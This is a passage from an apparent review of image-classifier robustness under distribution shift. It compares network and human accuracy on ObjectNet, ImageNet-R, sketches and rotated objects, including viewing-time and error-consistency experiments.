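Fast progress on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than equally fast progress on ObjectNet would be. Filtered language tests have the same weakness. When SWAG, a filtered test of common sense, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

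### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

Researchers had developed many methods that help with synthetic changes such as noise and blur, and hoped that these would also help with natural ones. Taori and colleagues compared the non-standard models' effective robustness on synthetic and natural shifts, and found that transfer was poor but not always absent. For image corruptions, the correlation was 0.24 with ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with ObjectNet. For adversarial perturbations, it was −0.05 and −0.26. The correlations between corruptions and the two sets of video frames were higher, at 0.61 and 0.52.

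Hendrycks and colleagues responded to an early version of this work with ImageNet-R, on which combining the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 10.7 points. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, because critics had doubted that synthetic blur resembles real blur. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave the lowest error.

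Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their comparison, and largely confirmed the result. The combination gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points, nearly the whole raw gain, because the network's accuracy on ordinary images had hardly changed. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

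The ImageNet-R results therefore refute the general claim that training on synthetic distortions cannot help with natural shifts. Still, the low correlations with ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 are good evidence that a high score on ImageNet-C is not a reliable sign of robustness to natural shifts in general. The two results are compatible if such training helps mainly with changes in texture and fine detail, as in paintings and blurry photographs, and not with changes in pose, such as overturned chairs.

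Hendrycks and colleagues' own results support this reading. In their test on photographs of clothing, they varied the garments' size, how much of each was hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. ResNet-50's average precision fell from 77.6 to 55.1, and no method they tried raised it above 58.3. Most of the gains came with similar gains on ordinary images. They concluded that none of the methods consistently improves robustness.

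*The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced ImageNet-R, takes too little account of general accuracy when it credits larger networks with greater robustness. ResNet-152 correctly classifies 93.2% of ordinary images of ImageNet-R's classes, compared with 92.1% for ResNet-50. If the odds of a correct answer had improved by the same factor on ImageNet-R, accuracy there would have risen from ResNet-50's 36.1% to 39.9%. ResNet-152 actually scored 41.3%, so its higher general accuracy may account for about 3.8 of the 5.2 percentage points gained. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test that increases shifts such as cartoon style step by step, likewise attributes part of larger models' advantage to their higher ordinary accuracy.

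### Why there is a line at all

Networks with such different designs need not fall on one line. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the pattern to how often models agree. If two networks with 80% accuracy made independent mistakes, both would be right on 64% of the images. Real networks are both right more often than that. In the extreme case, every image would have a fixed difficulty, and each network would recognise every image up to a certain difficulty. That level alone would determine a network's accuracy on both test sets, so a network that was better on one could never be worse on the other.

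Mania and Sra show that high agreement between models leads to a linear trend unless the shift is large. The 52-point accuracy loss on ImageNet-Sketch indicates a large shift, so their argument does not guarantee a linear trend there.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found linear trends in many other settings, including satellite images and small pictures with computer-made distortions. On photographs from wildlife cameras, however, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. A network's effective robustness therefore depends on which models are used to fit the baseline, since the network can be well above one group's line and exactly on another's.

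### Where the line fails or hides failures

The line is also only an average trend, and individual models can depart from it. In *CNS-Bench*, the convolutional network ConvNeXt was less robust than DeiT3, a transformer trained with a modern method, although ConvNeXt had higher ordinary accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues found real datasets on which the trend reverses, and models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

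Better models can also score higher on a shifted test set overall while doing worse on some of its images. In an invented example, a better model raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on three quarters of the test set and lowers it from 40% to 25% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 47.5% to about 59%, which hides the loss. This could happen if the better model relied more on a shortcut that fails only on the last quarter of the images.

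Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of images like this. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for the subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ordinary accuracy. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

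| Shifted test set | Images | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Everyday objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

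The correlation was +0.86 on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, so the remaining 23% of the images must have produced the positive trend.

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation can find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations with another. The reversals remained, though they were weaker when the two groups had different architectures. The correlation was close to zero on the hardest images, so the subsets were not simply the hardest images.

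The evidence that shortcuts cause the reversals is less direct. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the answers were unreliable, such as "extreme weather conditions" for the PACS sketches.

They did not test ObjectNet or any of the ImageNet variants. Of the datasets they did test, PACS is the most similar to ImageNet-Sketch, and its reversed subset was by far the smallest. This is mildly reassuring about the trend on sketches, but PACS has only seven classes. We also can't infer from PACS how large such a subset would be in ObjectNet, where backgrounds and poses vary together.

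*ODP-Bench* (2025) also suggests that shortcuts are the main weakness. It tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. The methods failed when the shift changed the mix of groups in which a misleading cue was strongly tied to the label. When the groups were the object categories of PACS, without such a cue, the estimates again tracked actual accuracy well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

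*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in the link between a label and the source of the data. It found no strong correlation between worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model did worst) before and after the shift, but it compared only five training runs with different random seeds, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Worst-group accuracy varied almost linearly with the strength of the shift, so testing a model at several strengths may predict its performance in use better than its ordinary accuracy does.

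## How accurately people label the same images

The drops described so far are measured against each classifier's own accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Showing that classifiers do worse than people also requires people's accuracy on the new images, but the papers that introduced the four test sets include very little data on this.

### The 95% and 90% estimates

The usual figure for human accuracy on ObjectNet is 95%. Barbu and colleagues obtained it by asking seven annotators which objects were in a scene. They call the result preliminary and do not report how many images they used or how they scored the answers. The annotators could also name several objects, which is easier than choosing a single label, so the 95% is not directly comparable with ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy of 29%. But the classifiers' top-5 accuracy fell about as much on ObjectNet as their top-1 accuracy, so extra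 guesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap between people and classifiers.

The 90% figure for ImageNet-A is even less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated it for their own graduate students and do not describe a test. The students had memorised the classes and chosen the photographs themselves, so other people would probably do worse. Li and colleagues tested two people, who both scored below 80%, though on a harder selection of images.

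Nobody appears to have published a test of people on all 200 classes of ImageNet-R or all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-Sketch. A test with 1,000 classes is a lot of work because few people can name a hundred dog breeds, so the labellers need long training. Shankar and colleagues spent a year on such a test with ordinary photographs. They found that people's accuracy on the 590 object classes was 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 10% higher on ImageNetV2.

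### ObjectNet pictures that people find hard

While drawing his boxes, Borji concluded that many of ObjectNet's photographs were hard even for people to recognize. Some objects were moving, in shadow or partly covered by the hand that held them. A printer was hard to make out in dim light, and a few objects, including a helmet and an orange, looked very different from typical examples of their class. Borji calls this part of his analysis "somewhat anecdotal", and he did not test anyone else.

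His conclusion is compatible with the 95%. If people fail on 5% of the photographs, that is about 930 of the 18,574 he looked at, and someone who had to find the object in each one would certainly notice that many. Barbu and colleagues also say a small share of their images is hard for people. The images their annotators consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a class or angles that hid the object's shape. ObjectNet's checks were permissive, so some pictures like these were bound to get through.

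Borji also observed that some of ObjectNet's classes are very similar, such as "padlock" and "combination lock", or "bath towel" and "dishrag or hand towel". This could affect the human score more than his previous observation. Whether "towel" is a correct answer for a bath towel depends on the scoring rule. If people had to choose the exact class from all 313, they might score well below 95% without misperceiving anything. Borji pointed out that listing the objects in a scene differs from recognising one isolated object, and asked for a proper measurement.

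He also noticed that the photographs ResNet-152 classified correctly with high confidence looked easy to him, and that those it misclassified with high confidence looked hard. This suggests that some pictures are hard for both people and networks, but he had already sorted the photographs by the network's answers when he judged them.

### Choosing among ten classes

In January 2026, two psychologists at the University of Plymouth published three experiments in which people and networks classified the same ObjectNet photographs. For the first experiment, Kul and Wills, in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), picked ten classes according to how well ImageNet-trained networks did on them:

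- easy for the networks: drill, plunger, safety pin
- moderately hard: TV, doormat, helmet, mug
- very hard: plate, vase, basket

The researchers left out photographs in which the object was blurred, partly hidden or cut off, or in which something else was in the centre. They took 60 photographs per class from the rest, 600 in all.

Twenty-five people saw each photograph once for 50 milliseconds (ms) and once for 200 ms. A noise pattern then replaced it to interrupt further processing in the brain. The names of the ten classes appeared on the screen, and people had to choose one by pressing a number key, a format called forced choice. The displays were short because signals in the human visual system probably travel mostly in one direction during the first 200 ms, as they do in the networks. Seeing a photograph a second time did not seem to help, since accuracy was no better in the second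 half of the experiment.

VGG-19, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. ViT-B8 and ViT-L16 are vision transformers first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. CoCa learned from 13 billion samples of images with text from the web. Kul and Wills gave every network except CoCa a new last layer with outputs only for the classes in the test, and trained that layer on ImageNet photographs of those classes. CoCa classifies an image by matching it to written class names, so they gave it the names of the test's classes.

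People were right 86% of the time at 50 ms and 92% at 200 ms. At 200 ms, they clearly beat the three convolutional networks, probably beat ViT-L16, and were about level with ViT-B8 and CoCa. At 50 ms, CoCa and both transformers scored slightly higher than people, but the evidence for real differences was weak at best. For the convolutional networks at 50 ms, the paper's results section reports that people beat all three, but its general discussion describes all but VGG-19 as comparable to people, so the lead over the other two was probably modest.

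This gap is much smaller than the one between 95% and 29%, mostly because the networks had an easier task. There were ten classes instead of 1,000, the last layer was trained for exactly those classes, and the photographs lacked the worst blur and clutter. A network that would have labeled a mug on a table "dining table" could no longer output that label.

The overall scores also average over large differences between classes. At 50 ms, every network did better than people on drills, plungers and safety pins. On plates, vases and baskets, people did far better than the convolutional networks, and the only network that clearly beat people on any of these three classes was CoCa, on baskets. Kul and Wills suggest that plates are hard for networks because a plate's outline changes from a circle to a thin strip as it turns.

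Some of this pattern follows from the experiment's design. Kul and Wills called plates hard because networks had already failed on ObjectNet's plates, so people could be expected to outperform networks on them, as on ImageNet-A. For the same reason, networks were likely to do well on drills. The averages over ten classes would have changed with more plates or more drills, and they don't estimate how people and networks would compare on all of ObjectNet.

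### The earlier abstract

The same two psychologists had already reported what was almost certainly the same experiment in a conference abstract, Kul and Wills's *A Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2023). Both publications describe 25 participants and ten ObjectNet classes chosen because they were easy, moderate or hard for convolutional networks, though neither confirms that the experiment is the same.

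The 2023 abstract reports "similar overall accuracy levels" for people and convolutional networks, but in the 2026 results people were more accurate than those networks at both display times. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so we can only guess why the two accounts differ. The abstract may refer mainly to the 50 ms displays, where the 2026 discussion also describes most of the convolutional networks as comparable to people. Kul and Wills may also have retrained the networks or changed the analysis in the meantime. The abstract does not mention the transformers or CoCa, which did best in 2026. In both versions, networks did much worse than people on some everyday classes.

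### Free naming and cropped objects

Labeling is much easier for people when they choose from a list of ten names, and for networks when their last layer is trained for ten classes. Kul and Wills removed both aids in their second experiment. People typed one word for the object that stood out to them, and the networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes with their original last layers. Half of the images were whole photographs, and the other half were cropped to a box around the object, as in Borji's work. One group of 25 people saw each image for 50 ms, and another 25 looked for as long as they liked.

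The psychologists first asked eight volunteers to name the objects, and kept only the photographs that all eight named correctly. This left 270 photographs in nine classes, with 30 in each. They replaced the drill, doormat and safety pin with the banana and the match. Their third experiment used the same photographs but went back to a forced choice, this time among nine names.

| Answers people could give | Image | Display time for people | People | CoCa |
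|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten class names | Whole photograph | 50 ms | 86% | 92% |
| Ten class names | Whole photograph | 200 ms | 92% | 92% |
| Nine class names | Whole photograph | 50 ms | 86% | 92% |
| Any word | Whole photograph | 50 ms | 71% | 70% |
| Any word | Whole photograph | No limit | 94% | 70% |
| Any word | Cropped to the object | 50 ms | 83% | 75% |
| Any word | Cropped to the object | No limit | 96% | 75% |

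With unlimited time, people did far better than every network. With 50 ms, they still beat every network on cropped objects but only matched CoCa, the best network, on whole photographs. Depending on the task, the same model can be slightly better than people, equal to them or 24 points worse.

The 94% for whole photographs is close to the 95% of Barbu and colleagues but does not confirm it. The eight volunteers had already removed every photograph that any of them could not name, so other people with unlimited time were bound to score close to 100%. Kul and Wills also scored people leniently in one respect, accepting "vase and flowers" for a vase, although a network could give only one answer.

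Cropping the images raised people's accuracy by 12 points when they saw each one for 50 ms, but by only 2 points when they had unlimited time. People can't move their eyes to another part of the picture in 50 ms, so they easily miss an object that is small or off-centre. Kul and Wills's claim that whole scenes reduced people's accuracy less than the networks' is true of people with unlimited time, but at 50 ms people lost 12 points and CoCa lost 5.

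The random rooms in ObjectNet's photographs probably misled people as well as networks, at least when people saw the images only briefly. Kul and Wills judged that 44% of the whole photographs had a background that did not suit the object, such as a plate on a bed, and that only 19% had a typical one. At 50 ms, people often mistook helmets for balls, bowls, mugs or plates, which are also round and smooth. Kul and Wills suggest that a kitchen in the background may have made "bowl" or "plate" seem more likely.

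### What a list of answers adds

The second and third experiments allow a fairly direct comparison of the two answer formats because both showed people photographs from the same set for 50 ms. People were right 71% of the time when they could type any word and 86% of the time when they chose among nine names.

Lucky guesses can explain only a small part of these 15 points. Suppose people recognise 71% of the objects and guess at random among nine names for the rest. Their score would be

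0.71 + 0.29 × 1/9 ≈ 0.74,

or 74%. The other 12 points must have another source, and the most likely one is that a list rules out wrong answers. Someone who has glimpsed a smooth, round thing may type "ball", but if "ball" is not on the list and "helmet" is, a vague impression is enough. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 25 people in the second experiment worked in a laboratory and the 398 in the third worked at home.

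Choosing from a shorter list of names helped the networks even more than it helped people. CoCa's accuracy was 92% with nine or ten names and 70% with 1,000. If one side chooses from a short list and the other from a long one, the side with the short list therefore gets an unfair advantage of 15 to 20 points.

Practice also matters, but how much depends on the list of labels. Of the two people who labelled ImageNet photographs for Russakovsky and colleagues, the one who had practised more had less than half the other's error rate, though practice may not fully explain the difference. In the third Plymouth experiment, people labelled the same 270 photographs twice and did no better the second time (86.2%, then 85.2%). They already knew what objects such as bananas and mugs were. Practice probably helps most when the list includes dozens of dog breeds, or so many names that people forget what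 is on it.

### Differences between individuals

In the third experiment, CoCa (92%) and ViT-B8 (90%) did better than the average person, ViT-L16 did about as well, and the three convolutional networks did worse. The standard deviation of people's scores was 13.5 points. If everyone had the same true accuracy of 86%, chance would produce a standard deviation of only √(0.86 × 0.14 / 270), or about 2 points, so people must have differed a great deal in ability, attention or equipment.

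The average was 86% and nobody can score above 100%, so a spread this wide means that some people scored very low. Participants worked unsupervised on their own computers, and some pairs agreed no more often than chance, so a few people may have pressed keys almost at random. The average probably understates what an attentive person can do, and CoCa's six-point lead over it does not mean CoCa did better than nearly everyone.

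Kul and Wills also compared each person's accuracy on all 36 pairs of classes. They counted two classes as different only if the person's accuracy on them differed by more than 30 points, or more than nine of the 30 photographs in a class. By this standard, 65% of people did equally well on all nine classes. CoCa was the only model that also did, and Kul and Wills took this as a sign that models trained with language recognise objects more as people do.

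The measure does not fully support that conclusion. Any classifier that scores at least 70% on every class will show the "human" pattern, however it recognises the objects. The result does show that CoCa had no class on which it did exceptionally badly compared with the others, while ViT-B8 had at least one, even though its overall accuracy was only two points lower.

### Drawings

It was well known long before ImageNet-Sketch that people can recognise drawings. In a 1988 paper, *Surface versus Edge-Based Determinants of Visual Recognition*, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju showed people common objects for 50 to 100 ms, either as colour photographs or as simple line drawings. People recognised the drawings about as quickly and accurately as the photographs. Biederman and Ju concluded that people recognise objects mainly from their edges, and that colour and texture add little.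 This would explain why people lose so much less accuracy on sketches than ResNet-50 does. However, their drawings showed the main parts of each object clearly, which many sketches from a web search do not.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested people on images from ImageNet-Sketch. Sketches were one of 17 kinds of unusual image, along with silhouettes, pictures in the style of paintings, and photographs with noise, blur or false colours. Ninety people did a total of 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 200 ms, followed by visual noise, and then chose one of 16 broad classes such as chair, dog or aeroplane. Before the test, they practised on 320 ordinary images and learned after each one whether they were right.

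Using 16 classes makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the task much easier than labeling ImageNet-Sketch with its full set of classes. A person who sees a drawing of a terrier only has to choose "dog". The networks still had their original 1,000 outputs, but Geirhos and colleagues grouped these into the same 16 classes, so confusing two breeds of terrier no longer counted as a mistake. The results therefore cannot show how people would score on all 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch classes, where ResNet-50 gets 24%.

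Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 52 models on 17 kinds of image. People were still more robust than the models on five of them: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The best models matched or beat people on the other 12. Averaged over all 17, people scored between 71% and 73%, compared with 56% for ResNet-50 and 83% for the best model, which was trained on 300 million images. People saw each image for only 200 ms and might have done better with more time.

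Their average shows that people do not always score close to 100% on strange images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that most tests of this kind come without human results, even though people may not find the images easy.

### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

The 2023 abstract reports that convolutional networks' errors resembled people's about as much as different people's errors resembled each other, which would suggest that networks and people recognise objects in a similar way. The 2026 paper found less similarity, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two observers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Between people, kappa was 0.79 at 50 ms. VGG-19 agreed less with both people and the other networks, with kappa values between 0.59 and 0.68.

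These values depend heavily on accuracy. If two people are each right on 86% of the images and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 74%, so they will agree on at least that share. With ten equally common classes, chance agreement is 10%, and their kappa would be about (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.71. Most of the agreement between people therefore comes from both being right, and a less accurate network will agree less with people even if its mistakes are no more unusual than theirs. Kul and Wills advise caution for this reason. They also found that when people and models both misclassified a photograph, they often gave different wrong answers, especially in the free-naming experiment, where people could type words that were not among the models' labels.

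Geirhos and colleagues used a version of kappa that takes accuracy into account. It considers only whether each observer is right or wrong on an image. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

c_expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the images. Error consistency measures how far the observed share, c_observed, exceeds this:

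κ = (c_observed − c_expected) / (1 − c_expected).

For two observers who are each right on 95% of the images, c_expected is 90.5%. If they never fail on the same image, κ is slightly below zero even though c_observed is 90%.

On the sketches, people's mistakes were very consistent with other people's but much less consistent with most networks'. The networks' mistakes were very similar to each other. ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16 and 0.67 with a small vision transformer, even though the transformer has a different design. Sketches that are hard for one ImageNet-trained classifier therefore tend to be hard for the others, but people often recognise them.

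Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. To support this, they compared two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet with textures from paintings. On sketches, the error consistency between the two was only 0.44, lower than between two different designs trained on the same images. On silhouettes, however, the difference almost disappeared (0.67 against 0.71).

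On sketches, a few models trained on far more images made mistakes more like people's, most clearly CLIP, trained on 400 million images, and networks trained on 940 million. These were the first models Geirhos and colleagues found to be more consistent with people than with standard networks. On all five kinds of image where people did better, more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes.

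There was no such trend on the other 12. Over all 17 kinds of image, the model with 83% accuracy had an average error consistency with people of 0.17, lower than ResNet-50's 0.21, although it was far more accurate than ResNet-50 and more accurate than people.

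## How long people need to look

People in the Plymouth experiments named 71% of whole ObjectNet photographs after 50 ms and 94% with unlimited time. Whether people beat a network can therefore depend on how long they have to look.

### One glance and one forward pass

When people look around freely, their eyes jump to a new spot every 200 to 250 ms, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. If a picture disappears sooner than that, they get only one fixation.

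A short display also limits how much the brain can do with the picture. Signals from the eye first travel forward through a series of visual areas, in what is called feed-forward processing. Signals then travel back to earlier areas and sideways within an area, and this recurrent processing can refine the first impression. A network such as ResNet-50 has only feed-forward processing. It passes every image through the same layers once, so it uses the same amount of computation for easy and hard images.

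Neuroscientists think that a mask, such as the noise pattern that followed each picture in the Plymouth experiments, interrupts recurrent processing but leaves the first forward pass intact. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 31 people who saw a mask either 17 ms or 600 ms after a picture of an object. From about 110 ms after the picture appeared, the researchers could identify the object from the recordings more accurately with the late mask, so recurrent processing probably begins to matter around then.

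One forward pass may be enough for rough categories. People can tell in less than 150 ms whether a new scene contains an animal, even with a strong mask, as VanRullen (2008) describes in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*. But a brief display only approximates a single forward pass. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that very short viewing times disrupt the first pass as well, so someone who fails after 17 ms may have received too little information.

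### Minimum viewing time

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, including several of ObjectNet's makers, used viewing time to measure how hard individual photographs are for people. They took 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet's validation set and ObjectNet, covering 50 shared classes of household object that are easy to tell apart. They cropped each photograph to a square around the object.

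Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. They then clicked on one of 50 class names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and nobody was supposed to see the same photograph twice. The researchers discarded 229 photographs because of wrong labels, bad crops and other faults. That left 200,382 answers from 2,647 workers on 4,771 photographs, or 42 per photograph.

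A photograph's minimum viewing time is the shortest display after which most people choose the right class. With seven people per display, that means at least four. Suppose, with invented figures, that a photograph of a hammer gets these results:

| Display | 17 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The photograph's minimum viewing time is 100 ms. Mayo and colleagues also give each photograph a difficulty score, which is the number of wrong answers out of 42. This photograph's score is 6 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 14.

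The minimum viewing time of a single photograph is imprecise because it depends on so few people. If 60% of all people would recognise the hammer after 100 ms, there is still a 29% chance that fewer than four out of seven will. The difficulty score uses all 42 answers, so it is more reliable.

Differences between home computers add further error. To check for this, Mayo and colleagues had 12 people classify 200 of the photographs in a laboratory, on a fast monitor. When they saw a photograph for 10 seconds, they were right almost every time, about 10 percentage points more often than the online workers, who were probably more distracted. When they saw it for 17 ms, they were right only half as often as the online workers, probably because many home screens change slowly and show a "17 ms" picture for about twice that long.

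The people in the laboratory were nearly perfect even on the photographs with the longest minimum viewing times. This is partly true by definition, since a photograph gets a minimum viewing time of 10 seconds only if most online workers recognise it after 10 seconds. Photographs that most people can't recognise at all have no minimum viewing time, so they aren't in any of the groups.

### Whether ObjectNet is harder for people

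The difficulty scores of ImageNet and ObjectNet photographs have very similar distributions. Both sets contain many easy photographs and few hard ones, even though ObjectNet's makers randomised the rooms and poses. Mayo and colleagues calculate that nearly 90% of performance on these benchmarks comes from images that are easy for people. A classifier can therefore score well overall while failing on the harder images. If 88% of a test set is easy, a classifier that is right on 95% of the easy images and wrong on all the others still scores 84%.

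The comparison slightly favours ObjectNet, because the researchers picked ObjectNet photographs in which the cropped object was centred and clear, whereas for ImageNet they started with all 50 validation images of each class. ObjectNet still seems to have more of the hardest photographs, so the two sets are only roughly equal in difficulty. The 10-second group appears to contain 345 ObjectNet images and 249 ImageNet images, judging by the model accuracies listed in the paper, which all correspond to whole numbers of images out of those totals.

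A more serious limitation is that cropping removed the clutter, so people didn't have to search for the object. They may well need longer to recognise objects in whole ObjectNet photographs than in whole ImageNet photographs. Mayo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how hard the objects are to recognise, not how hard they are to find.

It is also unclear what makes a photograph slow to recognise. The slow ones tend to look less typical, with hidden parts or difficult lighting. But the researchers found no clear relationship between viewing time and existing labels for 16 properties of ImageNet photographs, including pose, background and brightness.

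### Models on the slowest photographs

Mayo and colleagues tested dozens of models on the same cropped photographs. They first gave every model except CLIP further training on ImageNet photographs of the 50 classes. The table gives accuracy on the photographs that people recognised fastest and slowest.

| Model | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
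| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 49.0% | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 30.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 44.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (smaller) | 95.6% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 98.1% | 72.3% | 97.4% | 70.1% |

All of these models do much worse on the slow photographs. For most of them, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet is also larger on these photographs. ResNet-50 is 14 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the fastest photographs, and 38 points less accurate for the slowest.

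The researchers then compared this gap in smaller and larger models of the same family. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, it shrinks from 18 to 8 points on the photographs people recognize fastest but grows from 28 to 42 on the slowest. From the smaller to the larger CLIP model, it shrinks from 7 points to 1 on the fastest and from 15 to 2 on the slowest. CLIP was the only family tested whose gap on the slowest photographs clearly shrank with size.

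Other families also made progress on hard images. ResNet-152 recognises 31% of the slowest ObjectNet photographs, compared with 21% for ResNet-18, but the improvement on the slowest ImageNet photographs was even larger. ResNet-152 and the larger CLIP model are about equally accurate on the slowest ImageNet photographs, yet CLIP recognises more than twice as many of the slowest ObjectNet ones. CLIP did not have the other models' extra training on ImageNet, which probably helped them more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet and may explain some of the difference between their gaps and CLIP's. CLIP also learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images.

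### Objects in unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, by Netta Ollikka, Abbas, Deny and two colleagues, tested people and networks on computer-generated pictures of objects with no background.

The researchers chose 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a cannon and a frying pan. They ran an EfficientNet, the most robust network in Abbas and Deny's earlier tests, on 180 random rotations of each. For each object, they kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that EfficientNet got right and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet got every rotation of six objects right, so the set has 147 pictures instead of 153.

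Each picture came with two possible answers (for example, "stretcher" and "matchstick"), the right label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms, with a mask shown after each picture. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took 2 seconds on average to answer. The researchers tested five other vision networks and seven vision-language models, which learn from images and text.

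| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50% accuracy and these scores understate the effect of time. If people recognise a share r of the objects and guess on the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. On that assumption, an accuracy of 69.8% means they recognised about 40% of the rotated objects after 40 ms, compared with about 77% after 150 ms.

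Choosing pictures with EfficientNet's help made the test harder for networks, because they share many of its mistakes. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on those it had got wrong. The researchers put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the chosen pictures are typical of their groups, the five networks would score about

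0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

on random poses, instead of 67%. People with unlimited time were almost perfect on both groups of pictures, so the selection exaggerated their lead but did not create it.

After seeing a picture for 40 ms, people were about as accurate as the five networks on rotated objects, but people and networks failed on different pictures. The networks' mistakes were much more consistent with one another than with people's. All five networks labelled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. People had trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks did not. Similar accuracy is therefore not evidence that people recognise objects at a glance the way a feed-forward network does.

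The researchers could not explain why Gemini did so well. It may have compared the picture with each of the two names, as people can, or its training data may have included more rotated objects. The 3D models were also available online, so some of them may have been in the training data.

### Newer tests

The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, though some newer studies have tested related abilities.

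*Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested people and a Gemini model on geometry problems with figures at different angles. The angle made little difference to people. Gemini did nearly as well as people when the figures were at 90 degrees, but very badly when the angles were random. Its success at naming rotated objects therefore does not show that it handles rotation well in general.

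*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) found a similar contrast in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Across 51 tests, many used in clinics, the models matched or beat healthy adults at straightforward object recognition but did much worse at seemingly simpler tasks, such as comparing the lengths of lines or making out overlapping shapes.

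### What the extra time is for

Ollikka and colleagues suggest three reasons why people need longer for unusual poses. Information about a picture reaches the brain gradually and with some noise, so a longer look provides more evidence. Recurrent processing within the visual system may also need time. The visual system may also exchange signals with other parts of the brain, for example to move the eyes from one part of the object to another. Eye movements can explain only some of the improvement, because accuracy on rotated objects rose by 19 points between 40 and 150 ms, before people had time to look elsewhere.

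Research on partly hidden objects supports the role of recurrent processing. According to *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, brain responses to particular objects appear 50 to 100 ms later when the object is partly covered, and a mask impairs recognition of these objects more. But neither Mayo and colleagues nor Ollikka and colleagues recorded brain activity, and a longer display gives people both more information and more time to process it. Their results show that people need longer to recognize hard pictures, but not whether the extra information or the extra processing time helps them.

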